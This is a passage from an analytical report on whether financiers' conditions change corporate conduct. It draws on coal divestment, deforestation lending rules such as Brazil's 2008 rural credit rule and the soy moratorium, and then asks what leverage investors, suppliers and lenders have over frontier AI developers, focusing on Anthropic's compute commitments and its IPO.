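Hartzmark and Shue's result is compatible with the coal plant closures. They measure emissions per dollar of revenue, and acknowledge that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would drive polluters out of business, and a closed plant emits nothing. Green and Vallée's slides also report no measurable change in the carbon intensity of exposed companies' power plants, so there is no sign that the plants became dirtier. The danger is greatest when a company loses enough funding to cut corners but not enough to stop operating.

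### Conditions for an effective withdrawal

CONSOL's credit line suggests a simple way to calculate what a company loses:

Funding lost = share withdrawn × share not replaced

The company's departing banks had provided 70% of its credit. Other lenders replaced only half of that, so the company lost 35% of its credit. If the departing banks had provided only 10%, the loss would have been 5% at the same replacement rate. It would probably have been even less, because a smaller gap is easier to fill.

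How much the loss matters depends on the company's need for the money and on what it would do without it. The coal studies suggest six conditions, each of which can be checked in another industry:

| Condition | How to check it | Evidence from coal |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers the financing the company uses | Count how many of its recent deals the policy would have blocked | Broad policies reduced borrowing; narrow mountaintop-removal policies did not |
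| Financiers follow their own policies | Compare their deals before and after with those of financiers that have no policy | Banks with strict coal policies cut back; most banks with mountaintop-removal policies did not |
| Those leaving provide much of the money | Add up their share of the company's funding over several years | Banks with coal policies had provided about 60% of the industry's debt |
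| Others can't easily replace them | Measure how much new money arrives within a year, and at what price | Others replaced half of CONSOL's lost credit and 64% of mines' lost insurance relationships |
| The company can't continue as before without the money or service | Calculate how long its own cash would last, and check what the law requires | Some mines closed after losing the insurance they needed to operate |
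| Changing course is easier than cutting corners | Find out what the company would cut first, and whether it can still finance a safer alternative | Power companies could still finance other energy; heavy polluters with dearer capital polluted more |

These conditions come from comparing a few studies, none of which measured how much of each condition is necessary. Coal was also losing customers to gas and renewable energy in many countries, which made it easier for banks to leave and for owners to close plants. The same withdrawal would probably achieve less in a growing industry, where new financiers have more reason to step in.

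## Whether lending conditions protected forests

The coal studies are about what happens when financiers leave, but supporters of safety conditions mostly want financiers to stay and set terms. Banks, funds and governments have long set such terms for producers of palm oil, soy and cattle, who must stop clearing forest if they want finance. Satellites photograph the same forests every few weeks, so researchers can check whether the clearing slowed.

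### What a no-deforestation policy asks of a client

The strictest common standard for palm oil is "No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation". A grower that accepts it promises not to clear forests that hold a lot of carbon or rare wildlife, not to plant on peatland, and not to take land without the consent of the people who live there. The lender may require the same promises from the grower's suppliers. The policy also needs a cut-off date. If the date is the end of 2015, a company that cleared forest in 2018 can't qualify by promising to stop now.

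Soy and cattle clients are harder to check because they often buy from thousands of farms. A bank that lends to a soy trader has to ask which farms grew the beans and when their owners cleared the land. A calf may be born on a ranch that has just burned down its forest and then fattened on one that hasn't cleared land for decades, and the slaughterhouse often knows only about the second ranch.

Banks rarely inspect plantations themselves. Many ask for a certificate from a body such as the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, whose approved auditors visit a plantation and compare it with a written standard. The grower normally pays the auditor, and a certificate for one plantation gives no information about the company's other plantations.

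Banks can also compare satellite images with maps of their clients' land. This only works if the maps show the farm's boundaries correctly, and an image can't show whether the farmer had a permit. Brazil has designed a check of this kind for farm loans, described in Legal 500's *Regularidade ambiental como condição de crédito* (2026). It flags Amazon properties that have lost more than 6.25 hectares of native vegetation since July 2019, but the environment ministry says a flag alone does not mean the clearing was illegal.

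Villagers and campaigners can report other breaches through a grievance procedure, which requires the company, the certifier or the lender to investigate complaints. A complaint can reveal what satellite images can't, such as a forged signature on a land deal. But people can't complain to a bank if they don't know that it finances a nearby plantation, and banks often keep their client lists confidential.

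### Twelve banks and their certificates

In 2014, a group of banks and an association of consumer goods companies launched the Soft Commodities Compact, named for goods that are grown rather than mined. Twelve banks had joined by the end of 2015, including Barclays, Deutsche Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Rabobank. According to BankTrack's *Soft Commitments, Hard Lessons* (2020), they promised to help finance palm oil, timber, soy and beef produced without net deforestation. They also promised to work towards a system in which, by 2020, every client with significant palm oil, timber or soy operations in high-risk countries could verify that it met this standard. The second promise left out beef, although cattle ranching destroys more forest than any other kind of farming.

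The word "net" weakened the standard by allowing a company to clear 1,000 hectares of forest if 1,000 hectares grew back elsewhere. The banks' definition also required the new forest to match the old one in quality and carbon, but BankTrack, which campaigns against harmful bank lending, argues that nobody can measure or replace everything an ancient forest contains.

The banks relied largely on certificates to verify their clients' conduct, and each bank chose its own approach. BankTrack's *Six years of the Soft Commodities Compact failed to slow bank finance* (2020) reports that a month before the deadline, no bank had all its clients certified, and six had not reported what share were. The Compact's organisers agree that the world missed the target. *Banking Beyond Deforestation* (Rudgley and Ross, 2020), a review by the Cambridge institute that ran the Compact, credits the banks with better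 policies and reporting but accepts that reporting does not necessarily protect forests.

Rudgley and Ross also regret that the Compact included no banks from the regions where the crops grow. Its 12 members operated mainly in countries that import these goods, so a grower in Indonesia who disliked their terms could try a bank at home. Brazilian institutions provided the most credit to companies in these industries between 2016 and mid-2021, followed by Indonesian ones, according to Forests & Finance's *Financial flows and policy assessments key findings* (2021).

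### What campaign groups count

The best-known yearly assessment is Forest 500, run by the non-profit Global Canopy. It covers the 150 financial institutions that provide the most money to 500 companies with a large influence on deforestation. In the 2025 finance report, only 40% of the institutions had a public deforestation policy, down from 45% in 2023, according to Trellis' *Finance sector failing to curb deforestation, new report finds* (2025). Dropped policies explain only part of the fall. Three institutions had dropped theirs, but Global Canopy also stopped giving a passing assessment to seven others that had not kept up with best practice, and the list of 150 changes from year to year.

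The results of the next assessment were almost the same. Global Canopy's *Limited progress by the finance sector on deforestation* (2026) reports that 59% of financial institutions had no policy on any of seven commodities. HSBC and UBS each dropped a policy on one commodity, while Crédit Agricole, NatWest and three others extended theirs to all seven.

These figures are based on what institutions publish. Global Canopy's *Deforestation Action Tracker*, a related assessment of over 700 institutions, used only information from their websites. A bank could score well on a published policy it never enforced, but would score badly if it refused every destructive client without disclosing it. The Dutch bank ING, for instance, has detailed policies on six commodities, but Trellis reports that it provided over $6.6 billion to companies with no public commitment on deforestation. All 12 Compact banks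 ranked in the top 30 of Forest 500 on 2019 data, just before they missed their target.

Campaign groups also add up the money that financial institutions provide. Global Canopy calculates that the 150 institutions provided $8.9 trillion to the 500 companies as of 2024. That total includes ordinary shareholdings and loans for any purpose, so most of it may be unrelated to clearing land. The amounts also change for reasons unrelated to forests. Credit to the companies that Forests & Finance tracks fell from $43 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the economy. The total for 2021 had almost reached $31 billion by the middle of the year.

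To show that a bank's lending policy protected forests, researchers would have to compare the bank's clients with similar companies that borrow elsewhere. Suppose the clients' clearing fell from 1,000 hectares a year to 600 after the bank adopted its policy. If the other companies' clearing fell from 1,000 hectares to 700 over the same years, perhaps because palm oil prices fell, the policy saved about 100 hectares a year, not 400. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the Compact, so its effect on forests is unknown. Its record does show that the banks failed to apply their condition to all their clients.

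### Brazil's rule for every lender

The strongest evidence that lending conditions can protect forests comes from a rule that a state imposed. Brazil subsidises loans to farmers, and these loans cover about 30% of what farmers need in a typical harvest year. In February 2008, the central bank attached conditions to them in the Amazon. From 1 July, every public bank, private bank and credit cooperative had to obtain certain documents before lending:

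- a certificate that the property was in the federal land registry
- a state document confirming that the property met environmental rules
- a declaration that the property was not under an embargo, which bars farmers from using illegally cleared land

The environmental condition was weaker than it sounds. A farmer could replace the state document with a formal commitment to follow the rules in future, unless the property was under an embargo. Requirements were easier for small farmers, and some had none. The requirement for a land registry certificate blocked more loans, because many people in the Amazon farm land without secure legal title.

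The rule stopped at the official boundary of the Amazon biome, the zone that Brazil classifies as Amazon on ecological grounds. Assunção, Gandour and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Rural Credit on Deforestation*, used this boundary to measure what the rule did. They studied 175 municipalities within 100 kilometres of it, from 2003 to 2011, and left out those that it crosses. Forest doesn't end sharply at the line, and about a third of the tropical forest in their sample lay outside it. In essence, they calculated:

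Effect of the rule = change in clearing inside the boundary − change in clearing outside

This method assumes that, without the rule, clearing would have followed the same trend on both sides of the boundary. The trends had been similar before the rule, with clearing falling on both sides until 2006 and then rising on both until 2008. After the rule took effect, clearing dropped sharply inside the boundary compared with outside. Assunção and colleagues also allowed for changes in crop and cattle prices, protected areas, environmental fines and a government blacklist of municipalities with heavy deforestation.

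The paper estimates that without the rule, farmers would have cleared another 2,000 square kilometres of forest between 2009 and 2011. It describes this as a reduction of about 60%, but measures that reduction against expected clearing without the rule in one place and against clearing in 2008 in another, so the area is easier to interpret than the percentage.

Over the same three years, the rule also reduced subsidised credit in the affected municipalities by about $290 million, or 16%. That works out to roughly $1,450 of lost credit for each hectare of forest saved. Cattle loans accounted for three-quarters of the fall, and the drop was clearest in large ones.

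### Why it worked for ranchers and not for crop farmers

The rule clearly reduced deforestation in municipalities where most farm credit went to cattle. Assunção and colleagues found no significant effect where most credit went to crops, but there were only 34 such municipalities, so they could have missed a small effect.

Crop farmers had more alternatives to bank loans than ranchers did. Trading and processing companies supplied about 40% of the finance for Brazilian soy, and suppliers of seed, fertiliser and similar goods another 15%. A soy farmer whom the bank turned away could ask a trader for an advance on the harvest. Some of the coal policies were limited in the same way, by other lenders replacing the ones that withdrew, but here it happened even though the rule applied to every bank.

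Crop farmers also tend to use loans to produce more on land they already farm, whereas ranchers more often use them to expand into forest. Refusing a loan that would have been spent on better seed therefore does not reduce deforestation.

The result therefore only partly supports the idea that conditions improve a borrower's conduct. Some farmers may have registered their land or stopped clearing so that they could keep borrowing. But Assunção and colleagues think the rule worked mainly because farmers who couldn't produce the documents lost their loans and had less money to clear land. A financier that hopes its client will meet a condition and take the money is relying instead on the client changing its conduct.

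### Doubts about the estimate

In an earlier estimate, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2013) reported that the fall in credit prevented over 2,700 square kilometres of clearing, or 15%, in *Apakah kredit mempengaruhi deforestasi?*, an Indonesian summary of their research. That area is fairly close to the later estimate of 2,000 square kilometres, or 60%, and the percentages differ mainly because they are shares of different totals. Farmers would have cleared 18,000 square kilometres without the rule if 2,700 is 15%, but about 3,300 if 2,000 is 60%. The rule may have saved a large share of the forest near the boundary and a much smaller share of the whole Amazon.

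Brazil was also fighting deforestation by using satellites to direct its inspectors, and it published its first blacklist in early 2008. Excluding all the municipalities where these policies had changed or inspectors had been especially active barely changed the estimate. The influence of private agreements is harder to rule out. In 2009, Brazil's largest meatpackers promised to stop buying cattle from newly cleared land in the Amazon, which could explain part of the fall in deforestation in ranching areas.

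The loan records contain little evidence that ranchers moved their clearing across the boundary. Of 62,421 farmers who had borrowed for land inside the boundary before the rule, only 108 later borrowed for land outside it. Ranchers could have used savings instead, but those short of credit would have struggled to buy a second ranch hundreds of kilometres away.

The result may not hold everywhere. *When does higher credit lower forest area?* (Ruggiero, Pereda and Pfaff, 2026) found that cattle loans increase deforestation on remote frontiers, where ranchers turn native forest into pasture. Crop loans increase it where farms are spreading over pasture and remaining patches of forest. Elsewhere, farmers may use credit to raise their yields, which reduces the forest lost per ton produced, so a condition that blocks loans there could do harm.

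### The satellite check that Brazil postponed

Brazil later designed a stricter rule. Before making a subsidised loan, banks would check the property against a government list compiled from satellite data, rather than accept a promise of future compliance. The check began on 1 April 2026 for larger properties. Six weeks later, after pressure from farming groups, the National Monetary Council postponed it, according to Agência Brasil's *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027* (2026). The largest properties now have until January 2027 and the smallest until January 2028. Farmers whom banks had already refused could apply again.

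The farmers' complaint was reasonable, because the list can flag someone who cleared land with a permit. The council responded by accepting more kinds of documents as proof. But the delay also helped people who might have been denied loans under the rule. Wisentainer (2026), in *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*, identified farms in the state of Mato Grosso that received subsidised loans the new check might have blocked.

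*Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (Cardoso, 2026) reports a finding by the mapping project MapBiomas that about 15% of public rural credit between 2019 and 2025, or 92.4 billion reais, went to properties with alerts for deforestation or damaged vegetation. Some of that clearing was probably legal, and the loans may have paid for something other than clearing. Even so, the figure suggests that the existing paperwork let through many properties that a satellite check would have flagged.

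### Two financiers that left palm oil

The World Bank Group lends to governments and, through its International Finance Corporation (IFC), to companies. The IFC had supported the trading business of Wilmar, one of the world's largest palm oil companies. In 2007, Indonesian and international campaign groups complained to the IFC's independent ombudsman that Wilmar's plantations were clearing forest and taking land without the consent of local communities.

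The ombudsman's 2009 audit criticised the IFC more than Wilmar. It found that the IFC had broken its own rules by treating the deal as a low-risk investment in a trading business and not properly examining the plantations that supplied it. It also found that commercial pressure had influenced that judgement. The World Bank Group then suspended new finance for palm oil and resumed it in 2011, after adopting a new strategy for the industry.

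The complaint led the lender to rewrite its rules and some villagers to reach settlements with Wilmar through the ombudsman. The suspension's effect on forests is much less clear. Wilmar had many other lenders, and it announced a policy against deforestation only in December 2013, after large palm oil buyers and campaigners had also pressed it. The suspension covered the whole industry, so a grower could not regain World Bank funding by improving its own practices.

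Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in 23 palm oil companies in 2012, including Wilmar, because it considered their production unsustainable. The fund's managers based the decision on long-term financial risk and made it outside the Council on Ethics' public exclusion procedure. They disclosed the sales afterward, in the annual report. The companies therefore had no public warning, no deadline and no stated way to regain the fund's investment.

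The sales took no cash from the companies either. Many palm oil companies, including Wilmar, adopted no-deforestation policies over the next few years, and losing a famous shareholder may have added to the pressure. But their customers, who could cancel orders, were demanding the same thing at the time. No study appears to have separated the effect of the fund's exit from that of customer pressure.

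### The Equator Principles

Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003 as a common standard for financing large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. A bank that adopts them sorts each project by risk. For the riskiest projects, the borrower must assess the environmental and social harm, consult the people affected and agree on a plan to limit the damage. The bank writes these duties into the loan as covenants, and an independent expert reviews the assessment and later the monitoring reports. If the borrower breaches a covenant, the bank works with the borrower to fix the breach and can use its rights as a lender if that fails.

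This is close to what supporters of safety covenants propose, and well over 100 institutions have signed up, but there is little evidence about what it achieves. Banks publish how many projects they reviewed and in which risk category, but seldom what happened at the project sites. Comparing members with other banks does not show whether joining made a difference. Scholtens and Dam found in *Banking on the Equator* (2007) that the banks that joined were larger and already had different social and environmental policies, so their projects might have differed anyway.

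The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States shows one weakness of the Equator Principles. Many of its lenders had adopted the principles, yet the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe said that nobody had properly consulted it. At the time, the principles largely accepted compliance with national law as sufficient for projects in rich countries. The banks tightened this rule in a version that took effect in 2020. Four of the largest American banks, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, withdrew from the principles in 2024.

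The principles also leave out much of the finance that affects forests. They apply to loans for identifiable large projects, but a palm oil or meat company usually borrows for its business as a whole.

### A rule among soy buyers

Soy traders have put stronger pressure on farmers than most banks have. Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, which began in 2006, traders refused soy from Amazon land cleared after a cut-off date, which was eventually set at July 2008. They also agreed not to finance such soy (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*). Since traders are major lenders to soy farmers, a farmer who cleared forest could lose both a buyer and a lender.

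A study in *Science* found that the moratorium reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade, according to the Associated Press article *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). The moratorium applied on the same side of the boundary as the 2008 credit rule, so it could in theory explain some of the effect that Assunção and colleagues found. But the moratorium covered soy, and the effect appeared in cattle areas.

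The moratorium has now effectively ended. Brazilian law lets Amazon landowners clear up to 20% of their land, and farmers resented a private rule that forbade even this. Mato Grosso and other soy-growing states withdrew tax benefits from companies that applied the moratorium, and the main traders left it in January 2026. By July, the moratorium's website listed no signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). In August, the Supreme Court upheld the state laws but also ruled that the moratorium was constitutional.

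Competition law also threatened the soy moratorium. In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority ordered the group running it to stop its audits and publications because it believed rival companies were jointly setting terms for buying soy. Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* reports that the Supreme Court put the order on hold. The traders had run their agreement for almost two decades, so investors who adopt a common standard can't assume that a long and successful record will protect them.

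### What the effective rules had in common

The two rules with measured effects on forests differ from the others in who had to apply them, how easily they could detect a breach, and what the producer would lose:

| Rule | Who applied it | How a breach came to light | What the producer could lose | Measured effect on forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Commodities Compact | 12 banks | Missing certificates, which half the banks did not report | Loans it might replace at a local bank | None published |
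| World Bank suspension | One group of lenders | A complaint and an audit | One lender among many | None published |
| Norway's share sales | One shareholder | The fund's own analysis | A well-known shareholder, but no cash | None published |
| Brazil's 2008 credit rule | Every lender of subsidised farm credit | Missing land documents or an embargo | Cheap loans that ranchers could not easily replace | 2,000 square kilometres saved in three years |
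| Soy moratorium | Most large traders | Maps of newly cleared land | Its main buyers, and often its credit | 35% less deforestation in areas at risk |

Universal coverage probably mattered most, because a rancher refused by one bank could not get the same loan from another. Coverage has to extend beyond banks to every source of money the borrower can use. Soy farmers, for example, could avoid the 2008 rule by borrowing from traders.

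It helped that banks could identify a breach of the 2008 rule with little interpretation. A bank could check whether a farmer had a certificate from the land registry, whereas a palm oil auditor has to judge whether a village truly consented. But a condition that is easy to check may not protect the forest. Under the 2008 rule, a rancher with good papers and no embargo could clear forest and still borrow.

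Losing a loan also has to cost the producer more than it gains from breaking the rule. Subsidised farm loans carried a fixed interest rate of 6.75% from 2007, which was cheap by Brazilian standards, so a rancher who lost one faced much higher costs even after finding another lender. A palm oil company that moves its loan from one large bank to another might pay only slightly more. If a plantation on cleared land would earn the company $5 million a year and the new loan costs an extra $500,000, the company will clear the land.

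There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributed, and both effective rules operated while Brazil's government was separately punishing illegal clearing. Both rules also drew opposition from the people they restrained. The traders' agreement collapsed because states taxed the companies that kept to it, and one decision in May 2026 postponed the satellite check for every lender in Brazil.

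## How financiers' leverage over AI developers differs from leverage over resource firms

Brazil's 2008 credit rule worked largely because a rancher who lost a subsidised loan could not get the same loan from another bank. Frontier AI developers have more ways to replace a financier, since they can turn to stock markets, suppliers and lenders. Their founders or parent companies also often control the votes. But there are only a few of these developers, they depend on a few chip and cloud companies, and some have promised to pay very large sums for computing. The table compares AI developers with producers of coal, palm oil, soy and cattle.

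| | Resource producers | Frontier AI developers | Leverage over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for outside money | Existing mines and farms can often run on sales; new plants and land need loans | High at OpenAI and Anthropic; low at Google DeepMind and Meta, which live on advertising profits | Stronger at independent developers, but only while they are raising money |
| Alternative financiers | Local banks, traders, savings | Few private investors can supply tens of billions; a stock market listing reaches almost everyone | Changes with the state of the market |
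| Share of debt | High | Mostly shares and convertible notes; data-centre companies take out many of the loans | Weaker |
| Assets a lender can seize | Land, mines and power plants, which cannot move | Chips and buildings, but usually not the model | Weaker |
| Shareholder votes | Often one per share | Founders, a foundation or a parent company usually have the last word | Weaker |
| Financiers who are also suppliers or customers | Soy traders who lend to farmers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and others | Potentially much stronger, but these companies profit from growth |
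| Firms to watch | Hundreds of companies, tens of thousands of farms | About five | Stronger |
| Time before harm becomes irreversible | Decades for a power plant's emissions, weeks for a patch of forest | Possibly hours, once a model is loose or its weights are public | Weaker |

### Few developers and little time

A bank that wants to protect forests may have to check tens of thousands of farms, but a small team could follow every important model release by the five leading AI developers. A group of investors could also negotiate with all five in the same month, which would weaken a developer's complaint that its rivals face no such conditions. It is less clear whether the team could tell what happens inside the companies.

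Slow action weakens financiers' leverage over AI developers more than their leverage over resource firms. If lenders take three years to force the closure of a coal plant that would have run for another 20, they still prevent 17 years of emissions. A financier that takes three years to react to a published model prevents almost nothing, because other people have had copies all along. Norway's ethics council often investigated a company for months or years before recommending exclusion, while Anthropic released two new models in September 2026 alone.

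Financiers of AI developers therefore gain little from a policy of investigating harm and then leaving. They need conditions that apply before a release, and control over money or computing power that the developer wants at that time.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay for computing

Anthropic will need a lot of money over the next decade, but published totals for its computing commitments range from $417 billion to $895 billion. Journalists worked from different drafts of its prospectus, and Anthropic blacked out the total in the version it published in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

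The September figure of $518 billion is the easiest to take apart. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft, gives the amounts for six partners:

| Partner | Billions of dollars | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least 111.1 | No, it must pay for any shortfall in use |
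| Amazon | At least 110 | No, on similar terms |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
| xAI | Up to 84.5 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | Over 20 | Not reported |

These total about $518 billion. The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $413.7 billion, or 80%, the same share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

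The other totals count different things:

- **$417 billion** is what Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, call future compute and infrastructure leases. The contracts start in 2026 or 2027 and run for between one and 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, a summary of a *Fortune* article.
- **$542 billion to $567 billion** adds $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.
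- **Over $600 billion** comes from a later private draft that the *Wall Street Journal* reviewed. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic was negotiating for another $150 billion, which would have made $750 billion.
- **$807 billion** is an estimate by MarketWatch. It mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Mowshowitz each arrived at about $800 billion.
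- **$895.4 billion** is Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, from the amended prospectus of 2 November. It runs to 2045 and includes a small amount unrelated to computing.

Anthropic also kept signing contracts while journalists were tallying them. The maximum value of its computing deals with SpaceX, which owns xAI, rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft to $120.5 billion in October.

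The last total is the best guide to what Anthropic owes, but not to how soon the company will need investors again. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice the $69.8 billion of the commitments due within a year. It could have paid that amount without selling any shares. The public offering and the sale to suppliers then brought in about $118 billion more. Anthropic now has around $250 billion, less fees and whatever it has spent since September.

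Anthropic's computing bills will grow, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. The company's sales were running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. If sales keep doubling, Anthropic may never need outside money again, but if they stopped growing, it would need investors or lenders within a few years, and conditions on that money could matter a great deal.

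Fixed commitments also make caution more expensive. A mining company that pauses can send workers home and stop buying fuel. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months, it would still owe its suppliers about $35 billion at the current rate, and its customers might move to a rival's newer model. An investor who asks for a delay is asking the company to pay that bill without the extra sales the new model was supposed to bring in.

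### Suppliers that invest

The companies with the most practical leverage over Anthropic sell it chips and computing power. Its managers told investors that access to computing power is becoming the main limit on AI development, so a lost supplier would be hard to replace quickly. US coal mines depended on their insurers in a similar way, and some closed after the insurers stopped covering them.

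Suppliers have also become major financiers. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. AMD had earlier agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as part of a deal to supply it with computing.

A supplier can tie its financing precisely to a developer's conduct, as Broadcom's deal with Anthropic shows. In March 2026, Broadcom agreed to let Anthropic pay part of its equipment rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, another summary of a *Fortune* article, reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at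 85% of the market price.

On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year. If Broadcom converted the notes instead, it would receive shares worth about $11.8 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. The parties tied these penalties to revenue, which gives Anthropic another reason to release models quickly. They could have applied the same penalties to releasing a model without outside tests.

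Suppliers have little reason to want an AI developer to slow down. Amazon and Google each owned stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both earn money whenever it trains or runs a model. A supplier that forced a pause could lose sales and reduce the value of its own investment.

Competition law would also be a problem for a supplier that enforced a safety condition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies' interests may differ from its own. If Google stopped supplying chips to Anthropic over a safety breach, Anthropic could argue that Google was really trying to hurt a rival. A supplier would have a better defence if an independent laboratory decided whether there had been a breach, and if every developer that bought the same chips had accepted the same condition.

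The contracts limit suppliers as well. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can end the equipment leases without a default. A supplier that wants the right to stop deliveries after an unsafe release has to negotiate it before signing, as a lender would. SpaceX can end its agreement more easily, but it competes with Anthropic through xAI, so it is unlikely to serve as a check on Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic has worked to make itself harder to pressure. It has built software that spreads its work across chips made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it is starting to lease computing capacity in data centres that other companies build and run for it. These changes would reduce the harm from losing one supplier, but some would remain because computing capacity is so scarce.

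### Whether data-centre lenders can do what shareholders cannot

Lenders have a stronger financial reason than shareholders to want caution. In the earlier example, a developer's shareholders preferred to release a model at once rather than test it for six months, despite a 10% chance of a ruinous accident. Suppose a bank has lent the developer $5 billion and would lose all of it after an accident. The bank gains nothing from a successful early release, since it would get back the same $5 billion if the developer tested the model first. But the risk of an accident gives the bank an expected loss of $500 million, so it should prefer the tests.

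In practice, others often take on part of the lender's risk. On 26 October, Anthropic announced a $63 billion arrangement in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. That company will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the financiers can sell the equipment. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of what they are still owed.

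Suppose Anthropic defaults with $40 billion outstanding, and the used equipment sells for $15 billion. Broadcom's guarantee raises the financiers' total recovery to $29 billion, so Broadcom pays them $14 billion and they lose $11 billion instead of $25 billion. In the early-release example, a guarantee like this would cut the bank's expected loss from $500 million to about $138 million. The bank would still prefer the tests, but it would have much less reason to push for them. Most of the risk would shift to Broadcom, which wants to sell more chips.

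Seizing the chips Anthropic uses wouldn't give lenders control of its model, which Anthropic would keep and could run elsewhere. A bank can close a coal plant it takes over, but it would have to find another tenant for a warehouse of chips, and that tenant may be a less careful developer. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told *Fortune* that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Lenders who fear being left with such chips will be slow to declare a default over a missed safety test.

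Lenders have far more influence before they sign a loan than after. The purpose of a data-centre loan is as easy to see as that of a loan for a new power plant, and the most common kind of coal policy refused loans for new plants. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports Anthropic's warning that some of its suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that financing became unavailable. A few large banks could therefore slow a developer down without owning any of its shares.

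In return for the loan, a bank could require the lease to commit Anthropic to letting an outside laboratory test each new model, and could make further payments for equipment depend on the laboratory's reports. Shareholders who buy on an exchange cannot get such a promise. Nothing public suggests that the banks in the $63 billion deal asked for one. Lenders who care only about rent would have to be persuaded that an accident could stop the payments.

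A rich developer can also do without financiers who impose conditions. Anthropic told investors that money from its public offering could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of funding. Raising money from shareholders without conditions reduces the amount it needs to borrow from lenders who impose them.

### Two attempts to influence Anthropic's offering

The offering gave outside investors their best chance so far to influence a frontier developer, because Anthropic needed buyers on a particular day and could postpone the sale. Public officials who oversee pension funds tried twice to influence the company.

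The first attempt became public on 15 October 2026. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 people, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking the company to pause its US initial public offering (IPO) until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Levine wrote that Anthropic should "focus its energies on addressing these unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued that the same prudence should apply to the timing of the IPO.

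Levine had little financial leverage over Anthropic. The city's funds managed about $330 billion, but only about $7 million of it was exposed to Anthropic, his office told the news agency AFP, whose report Daily Sabah carried. That is 0.002% of the funds' assets. He also did not say that the funds would refuse to buy shares if Anthropic went ahead.

Anthropic did not immediately comment. By the next day it had contacted Levine, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), which relies on a single social media post. 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, also describes contact between them. It adds that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the same access as an employee to assess the risks of Anthropic's models.

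The access for METR was a real concession to outside checking, but it can't be credited to Levine's letter. In September, Amodei had proposed embedding outside evaluators, and the leaders of OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the idea. The approaching offering may have encouraged Anthropic to act sooner, though outsiders can't tell.

In November, six state financial officers asked more specifically for a safety plan, a time limit on the founders' special votes, and an account of how delays of 6, 12 and 24 months would affect Anthropic's finances. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

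The request about delays was the most useful of the three because the answer would show how much Anthropic stands to gain by breaking a safety promise. Suppose a new model would add $1.5 billion of profit a month. A six-month delay would cost $9 billion, a 12-month delay $18 billion and a 24-month delay $36 billion, not counting the effect of customers leaving for good. A company worth $1.1 trillion could survive any of these losses. If Anthropic instead expected to lose most of its customers during a six-month delay, investors would know that it was unlikely to keep its promises to wait.

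A sunset clause turns a founder's special voting shares into ordinary ones on a fixed date. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other asset owners, recommends a limit of seven years or less. Anthropic's founders lose their majority only once most of them have left the company, which could take decades. They had no need to agree to an earlier end to their control if enough investors would buy shares without a time limit.

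Levine had already tried this approach with SpaceX. In May 2026, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost wrote to Elon Musk and his colleagues about control of the company, on behalf of pension funds with more than $1 trillion (*Letter to SpaceX re*, 2026). A wider group, including the treasurers of Illinois, Oregon and Connecticut, followed in June with a letter published by the Maryland Comptroller (2026). SpaceX went public that month.

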